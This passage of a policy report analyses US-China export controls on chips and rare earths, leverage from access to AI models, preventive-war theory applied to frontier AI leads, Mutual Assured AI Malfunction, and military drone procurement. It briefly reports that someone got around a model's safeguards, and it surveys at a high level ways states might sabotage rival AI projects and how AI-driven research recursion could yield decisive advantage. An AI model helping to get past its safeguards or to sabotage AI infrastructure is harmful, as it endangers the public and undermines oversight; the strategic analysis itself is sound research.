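The test measures the power to coerce, which is only one reason to restrict exports. The Biden administration designed its chip controls to weaken China's AI industry, whatever Beijing did in return. Fishman points out that the two aims conflict. A government that wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan by threatening a cut-off should first let China become dependent on American chips. Cutting China off now to weaken it would leave less to threaten later. Both policies have had supporters in the Trump administration.

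### Rare earths against chip software, April to June 2025

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 it extended the controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip modified to stay within the earlier limits. Triolo writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the government sent Nvidia, AMD and Intel letters requiring licences for such exports, which it would normally refuse. On 2 April, Trump also announced very high tariffs.

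Two days later, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the requirement covered exports to every country, and shipments slowed immediately. In mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped rare earth exports altogether. Ford temporarily closed a factory for lack of magnets. The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended existing export licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

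Both governments backed down in June, but the United States gave up more. It lifted the new controls, allowed licensed sales of the H20 and at least implied that it would not introduce further export controls on China. China promised to issue rare earth licences but kept the licensing system, so it could slow supplies again. The American restrictions on software may have helped bring China to an agreement, but their separate effect is impossible to establish because they lasted only a few weeks and the two sides were also negotiating over tariffs.

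### The affiliates rule, the 0.1% rule and the Busan truce

Until 29 September 2025, a Chinese company on a US restricted list could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The Commerce Department considered this a loophole and closed it that day with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed firms own by half or more, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains.

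China responded ten days later with a similar ownership rule and a claim to authority over goods made abroad. A foreign producer of magnets, or of the target materials used to coat chips, would need a Chinese licence to export them if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. For example, a German firm selling $1,000 worth of magnets to a buyer in Mexico would need a licence if they contained a dollar's worth of those elements. Chinese officials would also review case by case any controlled export for use in AI or in making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*. The United States had already claimed similar authority in its own chip controls, which covered foreign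 goods made with American technology.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and new software controls the next day. On 30 October he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a one-year truce under which the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October measures. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. But China's own notice only suspended the October announcements until 10 November 2026, as Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026) notes, and the licensing system from April stayed in place.

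Both sides made concessions in Busan, and the United States again gave up more. It gave up its affiliates rule, which was already in force, in exchange for China's 0.1% rule for foreign-made goods, which was not due to start until 1 December, according to Mayer Brown (2025). China also escaped the threatened tariff, and fear of it may have made China more willing to settle.

The truce has since become less certain. In September 2026 the two governments extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. The United States had first considered three to six months and China wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року*. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo said that China could accept the short extension because the United States could not end its dependence on rare earths in two months and would have to ask for more. American officials complained that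 China was slow to deliver rare earths. A licensing system makes such delays easy, because officials can withhold permits without announcing a ban.

In January 2026, during its truce with Washington, China also imposed controls on exports to Japan, an American ally. In the first two months, shipments of the controlled goods fell by 43% and rare earth shipments by 78%, according to CSIS. Japan processes Chinese materials that go into American cars, weapons and chips, so the harm may eventually reach the United States despite the truce.

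### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip considerably stronger than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set by the January 2026 rule. China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff when they passed through the country.

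On paper, Washington gave way, since it had previously refused such sales by default. Fishman treats the change as part of the American retreat after the rare earth dispute. But Nvidia had lobbied for it for months, and some officials wanted Chinese firms to depend on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to them. The rare earth dispute therefore may not have forced the change.

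China then declined most of the chips. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. Still, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips and gave no reason.

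China's refusal of the H200 suggests that selling chips is not a reliable way to build leverage. China accepted slower AI development in the short term to avoid a dependence that the United States could later exploit. The H200 was also two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, so refusing it set China back less than refusing the best ones would have.

### Chips in third countries, November 2026

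Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Under its new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences too, with an exception for certain American companies.

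The rule uses both effects that Farrell and Newman describe. It can cut Chinese companies off from foreign data centres, and it makes exporters keep records of how those centres check their customers' ownership. The restrictions can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs American authorisation if it starts using such chips to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

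China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and the Chinese account did not mention chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's ban on supplying the American military remained in force.

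In the days after the rule, China was the side that held back. It threatened a response and then prolonged a concession, whereas in 2025 it took only ten days to answer the affiliates rule with severe controls.

It is too early to conclude that China has given way. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Both the truce and the suspension on minerals will have expired by then unless the governments renew them, so China can wait to see how strictly Washington applies the rule. The rule may also have had little to do with bargaining. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributes its timing to a scandal that had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with a woman US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation.

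China also published its own draft controls on AI technologies in October 2026. Because a draft doesn't cut anyone off, there is no evidence yet of who would yield. The controls would probably exert little pressure where buyers can switch to an American equivalent, as they can for most models.

### Why a lead in models gives weak leverage

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models as a security measure rather than a threat. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards when someone found a way around them. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). To comply, the company shut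 both models down for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The 18-day suspension came with no demands on other governments, so it cannot show whether one would have conceded. But it does show that model access meets some parts of the test. The US government has the legal power to cut off foreign users, and the effect is immediate. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so customers have no copy to keep using.

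The shutdown also hurt the United States badly, because American customers lost the models too. A company that could reliably check its users' nationality would avoid some of that harm next time, but the reaction abroad would be harder to avoid. Rhodium Group found that the shutdown strengthened the view among businesses and middle powers that closed American models threaten their independence, and made open-weight models more attractive.

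Open weights are the main reason replacement is quick. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer or its government decides. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so losing access to American models sets a state back by months, whereas replacing lost magnet supplies may mean waiting years for a new mine. Open weights also limit Chinese leverage, because a Chinese developer cannot take back copies of a model it has published.

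Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, weakens the American position further. To gain leverage, an American company must persuade foreigners to rely on its model, but any user with access could distill it into a rival. Rhodium Group reports growing calls in the United States to crack down on alleged industrial-scale distillation by Chinese developers. It says distillation only partly makes up for China's lack of compute, and that tighter American policy could disrupt it. A crackdown might therefore lengthen the American lead, but blocking more foreign users would also leave fewer of them dependent on American models.

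US policy already treats chips as the better point of control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule of 16 November formally removed a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced models, and that the government had never enforced the regulation containing it.

Fishman is more optimistic about models. He expects Washington to gain another powerful chokepoint if American companies keep their lead and businesses worldwide come to rely on their models. That reliance could develop for the most demanding work. Rhodium Group finds that companies increasingly use frontier models for complex, long-running tasks and cheap open models for routine ones. Losing access to frontier models would hurt most on the complex tasks, but for now the threat would affect a small part of most economies' AI use.

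### Does mutual dependence deter?

The main evidence that dependence has restrained both governments is how quickly they stopped escalating. The confrontation in spring 2025 lasted about two months and the one in autumn about one, and each ended with both sides withdrawing measures. After Busan, the United States effectively paused export controls that might affect China, according to CSIS. China has never put the 0.1% rule into effect. Triolo expects China's rare earth licensing to constrain American policy for a decade.

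Deterrence theory would explain the pattern this way: each government learned that the other could impose a loss it was unwilling to bear. But the restraint began only after each side had used export controls, and it has not prevented new ones. The United States introduced the affiliates rule three months after the June agreement and the rule on foreign data centres during the truce. Mutual dependence has done more to shorten the two states' disputes over export controls than to prevent them.

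Analysts disagree about which side would have the advantage if they escalated. The economist Adam Posen argued in April 2025 that China could answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one, and the agreements of June and October 2025 fit his view. Fishman thinks this understates American strength, because the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are harder to replace than refined minerals. He blames the American retreats on a low tolerance for economic pain. China's caution in November 2026 gives Fishman's view some support. But even strong American economic weapons will not deter Beijing if it doubts that American leaders will accept higher prices or falling markets.

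The argument against relying on another state's dependence is that each threat speeds up its search for substitutes. When the United States restricted chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies. The United States lifted the restriction within weeks, but the Chinese effort continued. Chinese companies have also taken a large part of their home market for AI chips from Nvidia. Triolo argues that the controls have made Chinese makers of chipmaking tools strong enough to compete with American ones abroad.

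Those toolmakers are still far behind, and none matches ASML in lithography. American leverage through chip equipment is therefore declining, but from a very high level.

American dependence on Chinese minerals will also take years to reduce. By Fishman's figure, a new mine takes nine years, so one that a company began planning in April 2025, when China imposed its licences, would open in 2034. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the United States could break China's hold in two years, but Triolo thinks replacing even part of the supply chain will take many years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Fishman recommends stopping short of full replacement and building just enough capacity outside China to end the near-monopoly and allow production to expand in a crisis, with allies sharing the cost and guaranteeing minimum prices.

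Firms that have paid to switch suppliers have little reason to switch back when governments suspend a restriction for two months. During the US-China tariff dispute of 2018 and 2019, affected American firms took an average of three years to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia, according to research described in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*. Both states can therefore expect their present leverage to weaken, which gives each a reason to use it early or trade it while it still has value.

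## Whether a lead in frontier models invites attack or deters it

A state that expects its strength to fade has a reason to use it soon, whether that strength is military or comes from control of rare earths or chips. If Chinese leaders believed that American models would soon give the United States lasting military superiority, they might consider attacking while they still had a chance of success. The same belief could persuade them to avoid a fight they expected to lose. The outcome depends mainly on how long the lead lasts and how far it shifts the odds in a war.

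### Why states attack before they grow weaker

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's terms, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. The weakening state may therefore attack now, even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

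Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition. If both governments value the future almost as much as the present, the weakening state prefers war to any deal its rival can credibly offer when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here d is the share of everything in dispute that a war would destroy, and Δ (delta) is the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning. The left side is the weakening state's gain from fighting now instead of later. The right side is the loss from fighting.

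Suppose that states A and B each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. A is developing a model that will raise its chance to 90%. If B fights now, it can expect 40% of the original total (half of the remaining 80%). If B waits, A will be able to expect 72% from a war (90% of 80%) and will accept nothing less, so B will keep at most 28%. B therefore prefers to fight now. In the formula, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. A could offer B everything until the model is ready, but that brief gain would not make up for a permanently smaller share.

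Now suppose the model will raise A's chance of winning only to 60%. B can keep 52% by waiting, more than the 40% it expects from fighting. The left side of the formula falls to 0.08, and the two states can reach a deal. With a war this destructive, A's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 25 percentage points before B preferred to attack.

Fearon's condition for preventive war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ later, c is the weakening state's cost of war, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that governments give to the next period compared with the present one. The more weight governments give to the future, the less the one-off cost c matters, until even a small shift in power would justify war. Powell's version is a better guide to a war that does lasting damage, such as the loss of cities or chip factories.

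Governments rarely go to war solely because they fear a rival's growing power. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it.

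### How a lead at another layer changes the calculation

A rival's strength at another layer of the AI stack can shrink the expected shift in power. Suppose again that A's model would raise its chance of winning to 90%, but that B's lead in drones and factories will offset 20 points of that by the time the model is ready. A's chance then rises only to 70%. B can keep 44% by waiting, slightly more than the 40% it expects from fighting, so it no longer has a reason to attack.

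How long B's own lead lasts matters as much as its size. B's factories reduce the shift in power only if they still add to B's strength once A has its model. If B's strength today comes from drones that A's model will soon make useless, B stands to lose more power and has a stronger reason to attack. China's control of rare earths falls between these two cases, because it will offset less of a rival's lead as other countries open mines and refineries.

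A rising state can also protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers called this compensation when a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Selling advanced chips to China would have a similar effect, whatever the commercial motive, because it would help Chinese developers stay near the frontier. Export controls increase the shift in power that China has to expect. But Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips it was offered, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing believing that frontier models will decide the balance of power within a few years.

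Nuclear weapons raise the other term, d. If a war would destroy half or more of what the two sides are fighting over, no shift can satisfy Powell's condition, because Δ would have to exceed 1. That makes a full-scale preventive war between the United States and China very hard to justify. Sabotage would do the attacker much less harm, so a far smaller shift could make it attractive. But its benefits are smaller too, because it usually only delays the rival, while Powell's formula assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good.

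### Would superintelligence give a decisive advantage?

The argument for preventive attack depends on a large shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect one from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how a lead of a few months might become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. The first country to reach that stage could pull far ahead before its rivals reacted. It could then develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation.

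The commitment problem would be extreme if one country gained a decisive advantage. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of this at more than 50% for a country with sole possession of superintelligence. By definition, other states could not then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so they would have little reason to trust those promises beforehand.

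In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that a lead in AI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. That would take either a first strike that destroyed the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A rival could get around even perfect missile defences by smuggling weapons into the country. It would also have time to respond while the leading country built factories and trained units for its new weapons. Fearon cites North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is minuscule compared with America's.

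Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, and it also implies a limit on what a leader in AI could extort, since a nuclear-armed state can answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. But a government that believes the opposite could still attack, as Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, points out in the same volume. If Chinese leaders wrongly expected the United States to be able to disarm them, they might act to prevent it.

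It is uncertain what Chinese leaders expect. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other, so they would have reason to worry about any technology that ended American vulnerability. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Such doubt makes an early attack less likely, but it also increases the risk of sudden alarm if the doubters turn out to be wrong.

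### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the temptation to attack AI projects could keep the peace. Under their concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM comes before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

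The theory holds only if rivals see the danger, can observe each other's progress and can sabotage it, and if the prospect of sabotage deters racing. Delaney groups the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. With 80% at each step, it would be 51%.

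In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn months into an unbridgeable gap. They also answer critics who doubt that governments would think so far ahead, pointing out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Plans for such attacks are therefore likely to exist, but it is much less certain that a president or a party leader would approve them.

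The most detailed criticism, in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that rivals struggle to observe each other's progress. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but those counts don't measure improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and a rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. Arnold warns that Washington might see China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason, or overlook a new model design and react too late. An agent who monitors a laboratory can also steal its secrets, and the victim cannot easily tell which the agent intended.

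Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this does not show that MAIM would work when visibility is poor. Their stronger reply is that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also propose inspections and checks on the location of chips. These measures would help, but states would have to agree on them before a crisis.

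Analysts also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long, ambiguous one before very advanced AI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress.

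The claim that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project has the best support at present. Delaney lists possible methods in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training runs and the cutting of cables to assassinations, missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would disable electronics. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and heat, security at most laboratories is weak, and the supply chain for the best AI hardware is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja say a powerful state could block that supply chain for months or years. A divided AI stack makes this easier, since China could withhold materials instead of attacking anything.

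Companies could make sabotage harder by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take a lot of time and money, so anyone who did it would fall behind. However, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank areas of work, and they put a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance. Such a strategy would aim to end the vulnerability that MAIM relies on.

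Protecting AI projects against sabotage but not missiles could raise the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that if a project became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten it only with missile strikes. The rival would then have to choose between accepting the project and starting a war.

Nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival country. A country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but Delaney considers even that a matter of degree. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no state has taken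 down the US power grid. Vague threats can therefore coexist with restraint, although states may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

A more serious objection comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Stopping a project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, because the project is gone either way. The state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still make racing less worthwhile, push developers towards less alarming methods and reveal a state's intentions if it continued. Their response defends MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it does not establish that a determined state would stop.

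Fear of escalation weakens the threat too. The United States might treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war, especially since they also support its economy and armed forces. China would therefore probably begin with cyberattacks or small acts of sabotage, which might not delay the project for long. Hendrycks and Khoja see gradual escalation as an advantage, because the other side could judge from each step how seriously to take the next. But it would also give the leading country time to repair the damage and protect what it had left.

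MAIM is more convincing as an account of what frightened states might do than as a system that would restrain them. Rivals already have the means to damage each other's AI projects. There is much weaker evidence that they could recognise the right moment to attack, or that the target would then give up.

### Cyber capability as deterrent and threat

Hacking is the clearest current example of how a lead in AI models affects security. Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in the British tests described earlier. During those months, the leader can search for flaws in software that both sides use, while the follower is not yet able to search as effectively.

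Hacking may discourage war if both sides are good at it. Fearon reasons that a commander who suspects hidden intrusions in his own networks cannot be confident that a complicated operation will work, and so is less willing to start one. A one-sided advantage is more dangerous. A state that could remove every intrusion from its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications could do very well in a conventional campaign, at least in the short run. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic, and he expects AI to improve defences as well as attacks.

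A short lead could tempt the leader to attack before it ends. In the earlier example, suppose A has reached its 90% chance of winning and expects to fall back to 50% when B catches up. A can expect 72% from a war now, and at most 60% once its lead has gone. A now has the same reason to attack that B had before, and if B foresees this, it has a reason to act even earlier. A brief lead is safe only if it changes the odds modestly. A seven-month lead in hacking probably has only a modest effect, because it leaves nuclear forces in place and the follower can repair many of the flaws once it finds them.

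Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes that each side can disrupt the other's AI projects. A country with better models may become better both at breaking into its rival's data centres and at protecting its own. If China could no longer disrupt American projects through computer networks, it would have to accept them or attack them physically, which is far more likely to start a war. A large American lead in cyber defence could therefore reduce the number of attacks on AI projects but make the remaining ones more dangerous.

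Cyberattacks are also the form of sabotage that states are most likely to try, since rivals already hack each other regularly and the victim may not be able to prove who did it. Mueller notes that this uncertainty weakens deterrence by punishment, because a state cannot credibly threaten an attacker it may never identify. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would do little after a deliberate intrusion, because the attacker would have a strong incentive to call it an accident.

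### Telling a stabilising lead from a dangerous one

A lead in frontier models is stabilising when the follower thinks that an attack would gain it little and that it could tolerate the result of waiting. A lead is dangerous when the follower expects a large, lasting loss of power and believes it can still prevent it.

| What to check | Signs of a stabilising lead | Signs of a dangerous lead |
|---|---|---|
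| Length of the lead | The follower matches new models within months | The gap grows over several releases |
| AI research | People still direct the work and set its pace | AI systems design their successors with little human involvement |
| Nuclear forces | Both sides are confident they could retaliate | One side doubts that its weapons would survive |
| The follower's other leads | They will keep their value | They are about to lose it |
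| Secrecy | Each side knows roughly what the other is training | The best models stay hidden, and large data centres have no clear purpose |
| Protection of AI projects | Limited sabotage would achieve little, and rivals know the project's purpose | One blow could cripple a project, or only missiles could reach it |

Analysts disagree most about whether to protect data centres from attack. MAIM's supporters want them to remain exposed, whereas Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out attacks. This is deterrence by denial, and it does not require the leader to leave expensive assets open to thieves and other hostile states. But resilience alone does not reduce the fear that motivates an attack. If the leader protects its projects and also hides them, the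 follower will probably assume the worst.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Delaney discusses one possible assurance, in which the United States would train its models to refuse any request to help overthrow a foreign government and to block attempts to build a model without that safeguard. China would need a way to check this, and Washington may not want to bind itself so tightly.

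On most of these measures, the American lead in late 2026 looks more stabilising than dangerous. The best Chinese models are only months behind, both countries have nuclear weapons, and China's strengths in manufacturing will last for years. The main warning sign is the American lead in compute, which is already large and could widen under the November rule on foreign data centres. If AI research came to depend mostly on how many chips are available to run automated researchers, a lead of a few months could grow quickly.

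Some danger would remain even with a smaller lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One presents a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Such competitors have little reason to attack out of despair, but each may think that one shortcut on safety will put it ahead.

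## How models and machines combine in the military balance

A lead in models or factories changes a country's odds in a war only after its armed forces have turned that lead into something troops can use. They have to adapt the civilian product, buy it, get enough of it made and train people to fight with it. A country can lead the world at one layer of the AI stack and still fail at any of these steps.

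### From a civilian lead to military power

Adaptation is necessary because civilian products often fail under attack. A pilot steers an ordinary small drone by radio, so an enemy can stop it by jamming the signal. Engineers have found two cheap solutions. One is a fibre-optic cable, up to 20 km long, that unspools behind the drone and cannot be jammed. A Ukrainian-designed drone with such a cable scored 99.3 out of 100 in the first round of a Pentagon competition, almost 12 points ahead of the next entry, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). The other is terminal guidance, software that lets a drone fly itself to a target the operator has already chosen. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) describes a Californian model, the Neros Archer, with this feature.

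Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, points out that only some military uses of AI need advanced chips. Running large language models, merging data from many sensors and advising commanders all take a lot of compute, but computer vision, which a drone can use to recognise a ship or a tank, often does not. China's chip shortage therefore limits the AI it can use in headquarters more than the AI it can use in drones.

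A shortage of chips may not constrain China's military AI much, even at headquarters. Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which Bresnick equates to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. But an army needs far fewer chips than an economy, and Beijing can supply its army first. The Chinese military also seeks American chips, probably through middlemen, and uses models from DeepSeek, which trains them on American hardware. Bresnick expects stricter export controls to delay Chinese military AI but not stop it.

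The best public evidence of what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to buy comes from their tenders. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar, track ships by combining several sensors, calculate satellites' orbits, hunt for intruders in networks and make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA is testing a lot of ideas cheaply.

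These requests show what the PLA wants rather than what it can do, because Probasco and colleagues could not tell which of them led to a working system and had no access to classified purchases. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. Of the 1,560 winners, only 338 won more than once. State-owned firms and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still led. Chinese procurement can fail by favouring familiar suppliers over better ones. Many of the requests also excluded companies less than three years old.

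The Pentagon's weakness has been its small drone orders. Under Replicator, which began in 2023, the US Army had assigned only 300 to 400 drones to its combat brigades by early 2025, according to Airforce Technology's *Pentagon must consider force structure in mass drone rollout*. Its successor, the Drone Dominance Program, is much larger and more open to young companies. Manufacturers compete in trials that military operators run, and those with higher scores get larger orders. Neros, founded in 2023, won orders for 14,000 drones in the second round.

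The American route is weakest in production. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to receive its first 30,000 attack drones by July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases*. By early June it had ordered 20,000. Neros had shipped its full share of 2,400, while nine other suppliers had together shipped about 560. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blamed the slow deliveries on a lack of parts. Only three suppliers had finished by mid-August, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. By late October most but not all of the drones had arrived, according to Brest (2026), in *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*.

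| Producer or buyer | Number of drones | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first round | 30,000 | Mostly delivered by late October 2026 |
| United States, second round | 60,000 | Ordered in autumn 2026 |
| United States, whole programme | About 300,000 | Planned |
| Taiwan | 8,000 to 10,000 a year | Estimated output |
| Taiwan | 180,000 a year by 2028 | Target |
| Ukraine | About 200,000 a month | Estimated output |

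The whole American programme equals six weeks of drone production at Ukraine's rate. The Pentagon is also counting on lower prices. It paid about $5,000 a drone in each of the first two rounds, or $450 million in total for 90,000. To get 300,000 for the planned $1.1 billion, it must buy the remaining 210,000 for about $3,100 each. It has also barred Chinese motors and battery packs from the second round onwards. The ban removes a chokepoint, but Taiwan's experience suggests that it will keep costs up, because manufacturers there already pay more to avoid Chinese parts.

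Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's civilian drones, and The Wire China expects this to help the PLA adapt and expand quickly. The PLA has also tried out commercial robot dogs for carrying supplies, scouting and guarding bases, though their combat roles remain limited. But to turn civilian drones into weapons, factories would have to add warheads and guidance that survives jamming. Some advanced robots also depend on precision parts from Japan and Germany.

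The last step is to train forces and agree on a doctrine for how they fight. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon office in charge of the drone programme, told Brest that American forces need hundreds of thousands of small drones just for training, so the planned 300,000 could leave few for a war. A new Autonomous Warfare Command should start work by October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Until then, most practical experience will come from the Middle East, where US forces received more than 1,300 attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

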